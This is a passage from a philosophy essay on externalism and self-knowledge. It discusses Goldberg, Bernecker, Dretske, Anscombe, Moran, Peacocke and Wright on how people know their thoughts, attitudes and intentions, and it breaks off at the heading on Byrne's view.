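Goldberg (2000), in *Externalism and authoritative knowledge of content*, also used real-life cases of memory, rather than imaginary planets, to argue that a justified, true judgement about what one is thinking does not amount to knowing the content of the thought. He argued that nobody can solve what he called a recollection problem while treating such a judgement as knowledge of content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a memory argument in reverse. If self-verifying judgements were knowledge of content, people's memories would be infallible in ways they plainly are not.

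An everyday example suggests how this might happen. A woman is trying to remember the idea she had this morning for her brother's birthday present. The idea was a vase. She considers a scarf, a book and a vase, then moves on without recognizing the vase as her earlier idea. While she was thinking of giving him a vase, she could have judged truly that she was thinking it, and the thought had the same content as the one she was trying to remember. If this were all it took to know the content of the morning's thought, she would have remembered it then, but she did not.

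The example shows that some people mean more by knowing a thought than having it in mind and being able to report it. But Falvey and Owens can explain what is missing. The woman again lacks comparative knowledge, because she does not know that the two thoughts have the same content. An individualist would have to say the same about her, because neither her surroundings nor her concepts have changed since the morning. So the case supports Goldberg's distinction but gives no one a reason to reject externalism. Goldberg himself ended the paper by speculating about how to turn the recollection argument into an argument for incompatibilism.

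### Goldberg's reply to Brown

Goldberg's later papers defend compatibilism more directly. In *The Dialectical Context of Boghossian's Memory Argument* (2005), he set out to answer the argument he had earlier repaired. He had not necessarily changed his mind, because he had never accepted the argument in Boghossian's own form.

His 2006 reply to Jessica Brown is harder to reconcile with the earlier papers. In *Anti-Individualism and Knowledge* (2004), Brown offered a new account of how externalists can explain self-knowledge and argued that it was better than the one philosophers had taken from Burge. Goldberg raised three objections to this claim. He mainly concluded from them that knowledge as such does not require the ability to discriminate something from the relevant alternatives, because knowledge of one's own thoughts does not. Brown was also among those who held that a switch is not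 normally a relevant alternative. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Goldberg was concerned that a compatibilist who relies on this gives up too much of Descartes's confidence about his own thoughts.

This seems to contradict the principle about rival interpretations. In 1999, Goldberg said that the informed traveler did not know the content of her thought because she could not exclude a relevant alternative that she recognized. By 2006, he held that people can know their thoughts without being able to exclude the relevant alternatives.

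The 2003 distinction removes the contradiction if the two claims are about different kinds of knowledge. Self-ascriptive knowledge does not require discrimination, since the judgement is true whatever the alternatives are. Conceptual self-knowledge seems to require it, at least for someone who knows about the alternatives. One could also attribute the traveler's trouble to what she has learned, since she was unable to discriminate all along. But if she can make the self-verifying judgement both before and after the news, she loses no self-ascriptive knowledge, so the news would explain her ignorance only if what she lacks is conceptual self-knowledge.

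However, the knowledge Goldberg defended in 2006 may be more limited than people wanted. Parent reads him as trying to regain for externalists a "skeptic immune" knowledge of content, which people keep even when skeptical possibilities are raised. By the standards of Goldberg's own 2003 chapter, Parent is right to object that accounts in Burge's style do not yet explain how people know what they are thinking. After hearing the news, the traveler still has self-ascriptive knowledge but can no longer say which liquid she is thinking about.

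### Intending to use a word as before

Goldberg's case depends on the traveler's intention to use "water" as she did a moment ago. This is a semantic intention, an intention about how one is using a word. Without this intention, the objection that her thought changed when she heard the news would be much stronger.

Kent Bach doubts that speakers have such intentions. When he uses a word like "that", he says, he is aware only of intending to refer to something, and he has no further intention about what the word should mean. Viebahn (2020), in *Ways of using words*, replies that people form intentions about words as part of carrying out their intentions to communicate. Just as someone who intends to repair a bicycle may form an intention to replace its chain, someone who intends to tell a friend that he can have a book has to settle on words that will convey this. Viebahn describes three kinds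 of intention about words. A speaker may intend to put a message into certain words, to mean the same by one expression as by another, or to use an expression as people have used it before. He calls the last a deferential intention, and the traveler's intention is of this kind, except that she defers to her own earlier use. Bach's doubt also matters less in her case, because he was thinking of ordinary speech, where people seldom consider what their words mean. The traveler has just learned that "water" may be ambiguous and makes a deliberate decision about it.

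She can know this intention very well. She intends to mean by "water" whatever she meant by it a moment ago, and she could explain this to anyone. To form the intention, she only has to think about the word and her recent use of it, so she would have the same intention on either planet. But she can know this intention without knowing which concept she is using. Similarly, a woman at a bar who asks for "the same again" knows what she is ordering, in the sense that she could complain if the barman poured something different from the last round. But if a friend bought that round without saying what it was, she may not know whether she has ordered gin or vodka.

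Intentions can also refer back much further than a moment. In discussing how to interpret a switched speaker, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Externalism and Self-Knowledge* considers Oscar's intention to pick out the stuff he mixed with gin many years ago. Because he mixed the drink on Earth, that description picks out water, even if all his words now have their Twin Earth meanings. Oscar could know that he has this intention without knowing whether the stuff was H2O.

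An intention of this kind can only preserve whatever meaning the word already had. If "water" had come to express a single concept that covers both liquids, as Falvey suggests, the traveler's decision to go on using it in the same way would preserve that concept. If there was no fact about which concept she was using, her decision would not create one. Goldberg also admits that he moves between the meanings of words and the contents of thoughts without arguing that they match. Bach and others have held that they can differ, because a community may determine what a word means while a person's own understanding determines what she thinks when she uses it. If so, the traveler might succeed in using "water" with one public meaning and still not be sure that she was thinking one thought.

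Goldberg does not explain here how the traveler knows what she intends. Elsewhere he criticizes Wright's influential account of self-knowledge for leaving a psychological question of this sort unanswered. The case also does not suggest that all intentions are as easy to know as her intention to use "water" as before. That intention concerns a word, and she can describe it completely without knowing which planet she is on. If she also intends to drink some water, she forms that intention using the concept that is in doubt, and she cannot learn from her decision about the word which liquid she intends to drink.

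## Knowing what a state is about without knowing that it is an intention

A novelist thinks about finishing her book this year. If she intends to finish it, she is settled on doing so and may have turned down other work. If she only wishes to, she would be glad if it happened but is not settled on it. She might also predict it, because she knows how fast she writes and how many chapters are left. "I shall finish the book this year" could express the intention or the prediction, or perhaps, said with a sigh, the wish. The content is the same in all three cases, so she could know exactly what her thought is about and still be wrong about whether it is an intention, a wish or a prediction.

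Sven Bernecker argued in 1996 that Burge's account does not explain how people know their attitudes. When the novelist judges "I believe that I shall finish the book", containment guarantees that she is right about the content. But if she in fact doubts that she will finish, she is wrong about her attitude. Bernecker concluded that, if externalism is true, judgements about one's attitudes are open to a kind of error that judgements about content are not.

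In *Remembering Memory*, Bernecker (2025) calls his position a weak form of compatibilism. He thinks externalists can keep Descartes's view that people have privileged knowledge of the content of their present thoughts, but must give up the same view about their attitudes towards that content. He holds that someone thinking that water is wet cannot tell by introspection whether she believes it, hopes it or is only considering it, and that her reports of her own attitudes are therefore on a par with her reports of other people's. This last step seems too strong, because even if containment does not explain how she knows her own attitude, it does not follow that she has to learn it the way she learns other people's.

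Perhaps she can tell because intentions feel different from wishes. Bernecker rejects the similar proposal that a feeling of familiarity distinguishes memories from imaginings. He argues that the feeling is sometimes misleading, and that nobody is entitled to rely on it without independent evidence that familiar-seeming images are usually memories. A feeling of resolve has the same weakness, since it can accompany a daydream about finishing the book.

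J. O. Urmson suggested that people know whether they are remembering or imagining because they choose what counts as success. What they say must match the facts if they are trying to remember, but not if they are making up a story. The novelist could try a similar test by supposing that December comes and she has not finished. If she had predicted that she would finish, she was mistaken, whereas if she had intended to finish, she failed to do something but made no mistake about the facts. The test is useful, but to apply it she must already know which standard she is holding herself to, and that is close to knowing what she intends.

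### What counts as intending

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 2001 paper by Gibbons alongside Bernecker's for the argument that externalism rules out armchair knowledge of attitudes, because what counts as "belief" might vary with a person's linguistic community. Burge's arthritis case suggests how the same could happen with "intend".

Suppose people in one community say that someone "intends" to do something only if she has made up her mind, while people in another also use the word for goals that someone likes and has begun to plan for. The novelist only partly understands the word, and her state is the same in both communities. She badly wants to finish the book and has drawn up a timetable, but she has not decided to follow it. When she judges "I intend to finish the book", she is wrong in the first community and right in the second.

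The novelist's case differs from slow switching, where Oscar's thought and his judgement about it change together. Moving the novelist changes what she judges about her state without changing the state. Her judgement includes the concept of intending, but the state does not, so containment cannot ensure that the two change together. Like the arthritis patient talking about his thigh, she has applied a concept she only partly understands to her own condition.

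She could avoid this mistake by describing her state in more detail, for example by saying that she has a timetable but has not decided to keep to it. Many mistakes about attitudes have nothing to do with the community. People who understand "intend" well sometimes mistake a wish for an intention. Individualists also have to explain how people know their attitudes, although externalism adds another way to be wrong about them.

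### How wrong a report can be

A report of an attitude might be slightly wrong and still amount to knowledge. In *Self-Knowledge and the Bounds of Authenticity*, Bernecker (2009) proposed that the report must get the attitude's polarity and direction of fit right. He proposed this mainly for past attitudes, though he thought it applied to present ones too. Polarity is whether the person is for or against something. Direction of fit is whether the attitude is supposed to match the world, as a belief is, or the world is supposed to match the attitude, as with a desire. A person who hated someone can know that she disliked him, because her report only understates her attitude. If she reports a mild dislike as hatred, she does not know her attitude without further evidence.

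If the novelist intends to finish the book but reports a prediction, she gets the direction of fit wrong. If she reports that she wants to finish, she may still know something about her attitude. Bernecker treats an intention as a desire for a result combined with a belief that some action will bring it about, and he allows people to report a complex attitude as one of its parts. Reporting a wish as an intention would not normally count as knowledge, because the report would add something that was not there.

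This account of intention leaves out that someone who intends to do something has settled on doing it. The novelist could want to finish, and believe that writing every morning would achieve it, without having made up her mind. Direction of fit does not distinguish her wish from an intention either, since both are fulfilled when the world comes to match them. Yet this distinction may be the one that matters most to other people, because her publisher can plan around an intention but not a wish.

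### "I hereby judge"

Some judgements seem to guarantee their attitude as well as their content. One of Burge's examples was "I hereby judge that examples need elaboration". Anyone who makes this judgement has judged that examples need elaboration, just as anyone who sincerely says "I hereby promise to come" has promised.

It is less clear whether this helps with lasting states such as belief. Antonia Peacocke (2018), in *Knowing Yourself is Something You Do*, holds that a person can attribute to herself the belief that something is so by judging that it is so. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Annalisa Coliva and others think that taking oneself to believe something can even constitute believing it. But a nervous passenger may read the statistics and judge that flying is safe, yet still grip the armrest and plan her next trip by train. It is doubtful that her judgement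 has given her the belief that flying is safe.

Intentions fit the pattern even less well. "I hereby intend to finish the book" sounds odd, though "I hereby resolve to finish it" does not. A decision might both create an intention and report it. But if the novelist formed her intention last spring, her report today does not create it. Even Burge's example depends on what "judge" means. In a community that used the word only for considered verdicts, someone who said "I hereby judge" about a passing thought would be wrong.

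### Reports that rest on no inner evidence

In *Externalism and Self-Knowledge: Content, Use, and Expression*, Dorit Bar-On thinks that people are as secure about their attitudes as about the content of those attitudes. When a woman says in the ordinary way that she wants a glass of water, she seems no more likely to be wrong about wanting it than about it being water that she wants. Bar-On calls such reports avowals, a term that excludes conclusions people reach through therapy, scientific findings, self-interpretation or careful reflection.

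Bar-On traces doubts about avowals to the assumption that people recognize their states by inner marks. If they did, a state might have the marks of a hope without being one, whether or not externalism was true. She proposes a different model, based on an observation by Sydney Shoemaker. A woman who looks at a bank teller's screen may learn that someone has $500 in an account and wrongly conclude that the account is hers. She cannot make this mistake about a toothache, because she does not first learn that someone has a toothache and then work out who it is. Philosophers call this immunity to error through misidentification. It does not make people infallible, since a woman who says "I see a canary" may be looking at a finch. But they can know such things about themselves without picking themselves out from other candidates.

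Bar-On suggests that people know the content of their states in a similar way, without picking it out from other possible contents. If the same is true of attitudes, the novelist does not first find that she has some attitude toward finishing her book and then classify it as an intention. This seems right when a friend asks about her plans and she answers at once, "I'm going to finish the book."

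The comparison with a toothache is weaker when the novelist hesitates. People ask themselves whether they really intend something, and they can retreat to a safer claim, such as "I certainly want to finish it, but I'm not sure I intend to." Nobody with a toothache can retreat in this way to the claim that someone has one. Bar-On can reply that the novelist is no longer avowing an attitude once she starts to reflect on it. But then the novelist has this security only until she asks herself whether she really intends to finish, and that is when she most needs to know.

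### Attitudes that require more self-knowledge

McCullagh (2002), in *Self-Knowledge Failures and First Person Authority*, argues that some attitudes require more self-knowledge than others. His main example comes from Truman Capote's *In Cold Blood*. Perry Smith and Dick Hickock are planning a robbery, and Dick insists there will be no witnesses. Perry replies that "the ineffable happens", and seems to think that "ineffable" means "unexpected".

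Perry can think about his own thoughts and quote his own words, so he has all the self-knowledge that Burge and Davidson describe. Still, as Dick complains, he only half knows what his long words mean. McCullagh's explanation is that Perry has stated that the ineffable happens but believes instead that the unexpected happens. A person therefore needs less understanding of a sentence to state its content than to express a belief with that content. Stating something and expressing a belief each guarantee only as much self-knowledge as they require.

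Intending may require more understanding than wishing does. The novelist could idly wish to write a sestina while knowing only vaguely that it is a kind of poem, but she could hardly be settled on writing one without some idea of how to begin. Content and attitude would then be less independent than Bernecker's argument suggests. But this doesn't explain how she can tell whether she intends something or merely wishes for it. People can also be wrong about the content of an intention when they report it aloud. If Perry announced that he intended to do something ineffable, he would probably be right that he had an intention but wrong about what he intended.

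### Dretske's claim about thinking at all

Fred Dretske, who supervised Bernecker's dissertation, goes further in *Knowing What You Think vs Knowing That You Think It*, arguing that people can know by introspection what they think without knowing in the same way that they think it. He suggests that they may have to find out that they have thoughts by some other method. This would block McKinsey's argument at its first step. Oscar could learn by introspection that his thought is about water, but not that he has a thought about water, so he could not use introspection to show that water exists.

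Many people told Dretske that his thesis made no sense, so he tried to show that it was at least intelligible. He began with Suzy, a three-year-old who does not yet have the concept of belief. We can find out whether she thinks the dog is loose by asking her, "Is the dog loose?" Dretske conceded that Suzy does not know that her answer is something she thinks, and he offered a second example.

In Dretske's example, Clyde's friend Harold telephones to say that he is going on vacation for two weeks. Unknown to Clyde, several practical jokers often call him and imitate Harold perfectly, so he cannot tell from the voice that the caller is Harold. He does hear clearly what Harold says. A critic might object that Clyde knows only what the caller said, so Dretske adds that Clyde traces the call to a telephone that only Harold can use. Clyde now knows what Harold said because he heard it, and knows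 that it was Harold because he traced the call. In the same way, someone might learn from parents or teachers that she has thoughts, and find out by introspection what they are.

Dretske also compares thinkers to thermometers. If a device is a thermometer, anyone can see from its pointer what temperature it indicates. But the pointer does not show whether the device is a thermometer, a badly designed wind gauge or an ornament, because that depends on what its makers built it to do. On Dretske's view, brain states represent things because of functions they acquired in the past, and people cannot discover those functions by looking inward.

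In *How Do You Know You Are Not a Zombie?*, Dretske applies the idea to consciousness. A zombie, in his sense, is a creature like a human being that is not aware of anything. He invents the word "crock" for a rock that you see. A zombie's world has no crocks, but a crock looks exactly like a rock, so you cannot tell that you are conscious by examining a crock. Dretske assumes that his readers know they are not zombies, and asks how they know it.

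The example of Clyde shows that knowing what someone said and knowing who said it can have different sources. But Clyde would have heard the same message from an impostor, whereas a creature without thoughts would have no content to discover. Dretske answers that introspection may work only on the assumption that one has thoughts, much as memory works on the assumption that there was a past. He can remember having granola for breakfast, which implies that the past is real, but he cannot remember that the past is real. The comparison with memory makes his thesis intelligible, which was his main aim, but he did not claim to have proved it.

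### Grundmann's reply

In *How I know I am not a Zombie*, Grundmann says that if Dretske and Bernecker were right, people could take this as a reason to reject externalism. He tries to save externalism by showing that Dretske's own theory of knowledge does not support their conclusion. For Dretske, someone knows something only if her belief is based on information about it. A state carries the information that something is so if it would not have occurred otherwise. Dretske argued that a brain state carries no information that it represents anything, because the same state could have occurred without the history that gave it content.

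Grundmann accepts this, but finds the information in the state's functional role, what the state does in the system. In a frog's ancestors, a certain brain state indicated passing flies, and snapping at them when it occurred was successful. Through evolution, states of that type came to trigger snapping. The state would not have this role without that history, so the role carries the information that the state represents something.

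Swampman seems to be a counterexample, since his states would have the same roles as Davidson's without any history. Grundmann answers that, on Dretske's theory, only the nearest possibilities matter, and a world in which lightning creates a person is very remote. Dretske could hardly object, because he also has to ignore remote possibilities, such as an evil demon, to say that perception carries information about the world.

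Grundmann gives a similar account of attitudes. If a state occurs in a "belief module", a part of the mind that handles beliefs, this carries the information that the state is a belief, because a perception would have occurred elsewhere. People do not need to be aware of the module to know that the state is a belief. In his view, this knowledge is introspective because they do not infer it from what they perceive.

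He also argues that people can know they have minds on Robert Nozick's theory, which says that someone knows a thing only if they would not have believed it had it been false. A creature without a mind has no beliefs, so it cannot falsely believe that it has one. When Grundmann and others suggested a similar reply at a conference, Dretske thought it too simple. Anyone who believes that a physical condition necessary for life obtains must be right, but that alone does not mean she knows that it obtains. He also pointed out that the reply does not cover zombies that have beliefs but no conscious experiences.

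Neither of Grundmann's arguments helps the novelist much. She could easily believe that she intended to finish the book when she only wished to, so her belief does not meet Nozick's condition. If her mind has separate modules for wishes and intentions, the module where her state occurs may carry the information that it is a wish. But when people mistake their wishes for intentions, they do not base their judgements on that information. Dretske's claim that we have no special way of knowing that we think may therefore be easier to answer than Bernecker's more modest claim about attitudes.

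## The view that we know our intentions by deciding

Bernecker assumed that the novelist already has some attitude towards finishing her book and has to identify it. But if a friend asks whether she is going to finish it this year, she may answer by making up her mind. In that case, there was no earlier intention for her to identify. Once she has decided, she seems to need no evidence that she intends to finish, whereas her publisher needs some, such as her word or her progress. Several philosophers have concluded that knowing one's aims differs in kind from knowing facts about oneself, such as one's height or temper, because people decide what their aims are.

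### Knowledge without observation

Most work on this idea goes back to *Intention* (1957), by the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. She was interested in actions as well as states of mind, and she used the term "practical knowledge" for the knowledge agents have, without observation, of what they are intentionally doing.

*Perception and Practical Knowledge* (Schwenkler 2011) quotes Anscombe's main example. Anscombe opens a window, and someone who hears her asks what she is doing. She answers "Opening the window" without first having to check what her body is bringing about. But suppose the open window also throws a spot of light on the wall, and someone who can see only the wall asks why she is making the light appear. She may not have known she was doing so until she looked.

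She performs one action with two descriptions. She knows it without observation under the description "opening the window", but not under the description "making a light appear on the wall". Anscombe held that an action is intentional only under descriptions the agent knows without observation. If a pedestrian says she knew she was operating the traffic lights as she crossed, but only because she noticed it, she implies that she did not mean to operate them.

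Anscombe also distinguished expressions of intention from predictions made in the same words. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, her test was whether the question "Why?" applies to the statement, where "Why?" asks for a reason for acting rather than for evidence. The novelist has expressed an intention if she answers that she promised her daughter, but she has given evidence for a prediction if she answers that she writes two pages a day and has sixty to go.

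Her best-known illustration is of a man shopping from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he puts in his basket. Suppose the shopper's list has "butter" on it, but he has picked up margarine. If the detective has also written "butter", his record is wrong and he should correct it. The shopper can't correct his mistake by changing "butter" to "margarine" on his list. He has to change what is in the basket, because the mistake is in his performance and not in his list.

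An intention is like the shopper's list, which helps to explain first-person authority. People usually refute a claim by pointing to facts that do not fit it. But if a man says he intends to buy butter, the margarine in his basket does not refute him, because he may have picked up the wrong packet. The example does not show that people are always right about what they intend, since the shopper could mistakenly tell his wife that milk is on the list. To explain why people seldom make the corresponding mistake about their intentions, we need to know how they arrive at their reports.

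### Asking what to do

Richard Moran's explanation begins with belief. If someone asks a man whether he believes that the shop is open, he normally thinks about the shop's hours, not about himself. Philosophers call the question about his belief "transparent" to the question about the shop, because he answers the first by answering the second. Similarly, he can answer "Do I intend to go to the party?" by considering whether to go.

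Moran distinguishes theoretical from deliberative questions a person may ask about herself. If she says "I don't know what it is that I feel", she is asking a theoretical question, which she answers by discovering something, perhaps with other people's help. If she says "I don't know what to feel about this", she is asking a deliberative question, which she answers by making up her mind. Moran thinks the deliberative question normally comes first for the person whose attitude it is.

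This method is not logically guaranteed to work, because whether a man has good reason to go to the party is a different question from whether he intends to go. Moran answers that a person may treat the question about her attitude as a question about her reasons only because the attitude is up to her. If her intentions no longer responded to her reasoning, she would have to learn about them from symptoms, as her doctor would. Moran argues that even if she became extremely good at this, she could only describe her intentions accurately and could not express her own commitment to them.

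Moran also replies to Boghossian's worry that self-knowledge would be no achievement if it rested on neither inference nor inner observation. He notes that people usually know without looking that a knee is bent, and can sometimes judge with their eyes shut that it must be nearly noon. They can get such things wrong and do better if they pay attention, so these judgements are achievements even though they do not rest on observation. The examples refute the claim that knowledge must be either observational or empty, but they do not explain how people know their intentions, because judging that it is nearly noon does not make it so.

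Boyle has defended Moran's account. Byrne accepts that people look outward to learn about their own minds, but he rejects Moran's version of the idea and regards intention as a particularly difficult case. One difficulty is that the answer to "What shall I do?" is a decision to act, whereas "I intend to act" is a statement about oneself, so Moran's account still needs a step from the decision to the statement.

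### When a decision is also a report

Antonia Peacocke argues that this step is unnecessary because a decision can itself be a self-report. Suppose a woman wants to say whether she intends to go to a party. She sets out to attribute an intention about the party to herself by deciding whether to go, and she decides to go. Because she decided with this aim, a single mental act is both a decision to go and a judgement that she intends to go, much as raising a hand at an auction can be a way of making a bid.

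Her judgement is true because deciding to do something is enough for intending it at that moment. Peacocke gives several reasons for also counting it as knowledge. The woman is conscious of what she has decided. She has the concept of intention, which on Peacocke's view requires her to recognize that one attributes an intention to oneself by deciding, not by imagining or recalling something. She also knows that she is deciding, rather than daydreaming or predicting, because she is deciding intentionally. Nobody else can report her intention in this way, because they cannot make her decisions.

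The last of these reasons extends Anscombe's idea of practical knowledge to mental acts, and it addresses Bernecker's problem of how people know which attitude they have. Peacocke does not claim that people can decide whatever they like. A woman can choose to start deciding whether to go to the party, but she cannot choose in advance to decide to go, since she would then already have decided.

Peacocke argues that anyone who tries to engage in deciding succeeds. A person who tries to decide holds her thoughts to the standards for decisions, such as not thinking the action impossible. Anyone who has the concept of a decision can reason well enough to count as deciding. This seems right about starting to decide but less convincing about finishing. Someone may spend an evening weighing up a job offer, think "I'll take it", and find at breakfast that she is still weighing it up. She knew that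 she was engaged in deciding, but she could not tell from this whether "I'll take it" was her decision or only another way of trying out the idea. Peacocke's account works best when a decision is clear and has just been made.

### Wright: judgements that help to make themselves true

Wright gives an even larger role to the person's own judgement. The lecture notes *Wright on response-dependence and self-knowledge* (2004) introduce his view with the example of being fashionable. Whether a hat is fashionable depends on what certain people think of it, whereas whether something is pear-shaped does not depend on anyone's opinion. Wright thinks that intention is more like being fashionable, except that the opinion that matters is the person's own.

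His claim is that, under suitable conditions, a person intends to do something if and only if she judges that she intends to do it. Hossein Khani, in *Intention, Judgement-Dependence and Self-Deception*, lists the conditions:

- She has the concepts that she needs to make the judgement.
- She is attending to the question of what she intends.
- She is not deceiving herself about the matter.

A very good detector of intentions would also agree with the facts under the right conditions, so Wright needs more than such agreement to show that a person's judgements determine the facts about her intentions. He requires that anyone who understands the concept of intention can know, without investigation, that the judgements and the facts agree under these conditions. The conditions must not presuppose what the person intends, and they must not amount to "whatever it takes for her to be right". Finally,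 the best explanation of all this must be that her judgement helps make it true that she has the intention.

The condition about self-deception is a problem because "self-deception" could cover any motivated mistake about one's intentions, and ruling out every such mistake comes close to requiring "whatever it takes" for someone to be right about them. Wright therefore removes it from the list and treats it as a presumption. Other people are entitled to assume that a woman is not deceiving herself about her intentions unless they have evidence that she is. On this view, she has authority because other people grant it to anyone they take seriously as a rational person, not because she can observe her own mind better than they can.

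According to the lecture notes, Mark Johnston objected that the account makes ordinary explanations impossible. It seems correct to say that a man believes he intends to travel tomorrow because he does intend to. If intending amounted to believing under good conditions that one intends, we could replace this explanation with "he believes it because he is attentive and believes it", which explains nothing. The objection assumes that two claims can replace each other in an explanation whenever we can know without investigation that the claims are equivalent, which is plausible but not obvious. *Intention detecting* (1994) makes a more limited objection, that people may detect their own intentions even if Wright is right about how the concept of intention works. In the same way, what counts as red may depend on how things look to normal observers, but a shopper still finds out that a tomato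 is red by looking at it.

Sanford Goldberg (1999), in *The Psychology and Epistemology of Self-Knowledge*, calls Wright's account the most influential explanation of why self-knowledge counts as knowledge, and perhaps the only acceptable one. But he argues that Wright explains why others should take a person's word about his intentions without adequately explaining how the person comes to judge them correctly. Goldberg holds that nobody should accept the account until someone answers this psychological question.

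Suppose a man says at noon that he intends to catch the six o'clock train, tells his wife the same at three, and leaves for the station at half past five. If nothing led him to that judgement rather than another, it would be a remarkable coincidence that he repeated it and then acted on it. Goldberg considers Wright's own answer and another, based on the idea that people interpret themselves, that he develops from a proposal by Rockney Jacobsen. He finds neither adequate. Moran makes the related complaint that Wright's conditions allow that people might work out their intentions by watching their own behavior, while everyone else follows a rule of accepting the results. People would then have authority about their intentions without having any special way of knowing them.

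Moran and Peacocke can offer the answer that Wright lacks. The man judges that he intends to catch the train because he has decided to catch it, and the same decision later leads him to go to the station. But then the decision creates the intention, and any further judgement that he has it plays no part. This view is also easier to reconcile with animals' intentions, which the lecture notes raise as a question for Wright. A cat stalking a bird seems to intend to catch it, though it presumably makes no judgements about its intentions.

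### Old intentions

If people know their intentions by deciding, it is unclear how they know the intentions they formed long ago. The novelist decided last spring to finish her book. If someone asks her today whether she intends to finish it, she could consider the question afresh. If she decides to finish it, she will be right about what she now intends, but she will not have found out what she decided in the spring. If she decides against it, she will have changed her mind rather than corrected a mistake.

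Usually she would do neither, because one purpose of deciding is to avoid deciding again. Moran imagines someone who tosses a coin to settle a question, then tosses it again "to make sure". The second toss shows that he did not let the first one settle anything. A woman who reconsidered her plans whenever anyone asked about them would likewise have settled nothing. So knowledge of a lasting intention has to come at least partly from memory.

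Deciding what to do may not reveal an intention that a person has forgotten. Suppose a man agrees in March to give a talk on the fifth of June and then forgets about it. In May a friend asks what he is doing that day, and he thinks it over and decides to go sailing. He is right that he intends to go sailing. But he may also still intend to give the talk, since he has bought a train ticket, and when he sees a poster for it he will probably say "I forgot I was doing that" and cancel the boat. If so, by asking himself what to do he learned of the intention he was forming but not of the one he already had.

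A defender of the deciding view can reply that remembering a decision is not enough for knowing that one still intends to carry it out. The novelist might remember deciding to finish and still wonder whether she means to. When she says "Yes, I'm going to finish it", she treats the matter as settled and commits herself again, even if she does not reconsider her reasons. This seems right, but it gives deciding a smaller role than it has with new intentions, because she already remembers what she had planned and her present commitment makes it still her plan.

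### Broken resolutions

Suppose the novelist resolves to write every morning, and the next day she stays in bed. The comparison with the shopping list suggests that she had the intention and failed to act on it. Annalisa Coliva's view, as Hossein Khani describes it, supports this. Coliva treats intentions of this kind as commitments and distinguishes them from dispositions, or tendencies to behave in a certain way. If someone never acts on a supposed disposition, we have reason to doubt that it exists. But a person can fail to live up to a commitment and still have it, so the novelist may have been right about what she intended.

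Moran discusses Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a gambler who has sincerely resolved to stop. When he approaches the gaming table, he finds that yesterday's resolution will not hold him back unless he commits to it again. He would be evading responsibility if he treated the resolution as a force inside him that might not be strong enough, since whether he keeps it is up to him. He would also be evading something if he ignored how often he has broken such resolutions. Although his decision can settle what he intends, his record is better evidence of what he will do.

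Wright acknowledged a more difficult case, in which people deceive themselves into thinking that they have formed an intention, usually one that would be good to have and hard to carry out. A man might announce every January that he is going to learn Italian and never open a book. Perhaps he intends to each year but his will is weak, or perhaps he has never intended to. He may be unable to tell which, because he would say the same words and feel the same resolve either way. His later conduct is better evidence, such as whether he ever sets aside an evening for Italian and whether it bothers him to miss one.

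Coliva's distinction does not help here, because the question is whether the man made a commitment at all. Hossein Khani argues that such cases do not threaten Wright's general account. If people were deceived about most of their intentions, they would not count as rational subjects who understood the concept of intention, so real cases must be isolated failures. That may protect Wright's theory, but it does not help the man know whether he really intends to learn Italian. Elizabeth Fricker, whose chapter Wright and colleagues summarize, argues that no coherent account can make people's authority about their minds wholly a matter of how mental concepts work. Any concept that people can apply to themselves without inference must also have other criteria. If she is right, what a man does can count against what he says he intends.

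### Doing something and meaning to do it

Anscombe thought that people have practical knowledge of what they are actually doing as well as what they intend, and she summed up her view of action in the words "I do what happens". She raised the obvious objection herself, that when a man paints a wall yellow, it is hard to believe he knows without observation that the wall is turning yellow. As Schwenkler spells out the problem, many actions require changes in the world beyond the agent's body, and agents often know only by perception that these changes are taking place. So it seems that they often know only by perception what they are intentionally doing.

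One response is that the painter knows without observation only what he is trying to do. Anscombe rejected this as a false way out, and Ozaltun, in an article about a disputed section of *Intention*, also argues that practical knowledge is knowledge of what happens. On this reading, limiting practical knowledge to something independent of events makes Anscombe's claim easier to believe but changes what she meant.

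Another response relies on the fact that people can be doing something they never finish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man who is hit by a car as he steps off the curb. He was crossing the road, even though he never got across. Perhaps, then, an agent can know what he is doing without knowing how it will turn out. But Schwenkler quotes Kevin Falvey on the limits of this idea. If a woman puts the kettle on and the telephone interrupts her, she can say later that she was making tea, but if the stove was broken all along, she can say only that she was trying to. Similarly, a man who has picked up a tin of white paint by mistake is not painting the wall yellow, however firmly he intends to.

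Kieran Setiya holds that intending to do something involves believing that one is doing it or will do it, and that knowing how to do it justifies the belief. Schwenkler replies that even a skilled painter may have to look at the wall to know that he is giving it a perfectly even coat. Antonia Peacocke sees strong evidence that an intention is not a kind of belief. It is absurd to say "It is raining, but I don't believe it", although both parts could be true, and she finds no statement about intentions that is absurd in just the same way. Unlike Setiya, Sarah Paul thinks that people infer what they are doing from what they intend and what they know about their circumstances.

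Schwenkler's own solution is to allow practical knowledge to depend on perception. In his view, it is special because of the part it plays in the action. The painter sees the color going on and changes his strokes to keep it even, so his awareness helps to bring about the thing he is aware of. When Anscombe notices the light on the wall, her awareness does nothing to produce the light. This view fits Anscombe's description of practical knowledge as the cause of what it understands, and it allows that the painter may need to see what he is doing. But it also means that such knowledge is not armchair knowledge. The shopper who has picked up margarine may know from the armchair that he intends to buy butter, but if he thinks he is buying it, he is wrong, and he would have to look in the basket to find out.

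### What a decision leaves open

In his early statements of the view, Wright said that people have a right to declare what would satisfy their intentions, as well as what those intentions are. If that were so, a person could settle the content of an intention as well as the attitude. Boghossian objected that judgements cannot give all mental states their content. According to the lecture notes, he argued that a judgement can make something true only if it already has a content. This objection is weaker against the idea that a person settles her attitude. Even if the content of "I intend to finish the book" comes from somewhere else, the novelist can still make it true that she intends to finish the book by deciding to finish it.

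Suppose that the Londoner who knows only that chicory is a bitter salad leaf decides to buy some. Her decision makes it true that she intends to buy chicory, rather than merely considering it. She can also decide how much to buy and where. But if externalism is right, she does not decide which plant would fulfil her intention, because that depends on how people in Britain use the word. If she comes home with the curly-leaved plant that the British call endive, she has not done what she set out to do, even if she declares that it is just what she wanted. She could resolve to call that plant "chicory" from now on, but that would be a new intention about a word and would not change what she went out to buy. For the same reason, Oscar can decide to drink some "water", but he does not decide which liquid his intention is about.

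## The view that we infer our intentions

On the deciding view, the novelist's word about her intention is special because she makes the intention herself. Other philosophers think she has to infer what she intends from something else she knows, though she may do so too quickly to notice. Alex Byrne thinks she infers it from a belief about what she will do, Sarah Paul thinks she usually infers it from a decision, and Peter Carruthers thinks she relies on much the same kind of evidence that other people would use.

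### Byrne's rule

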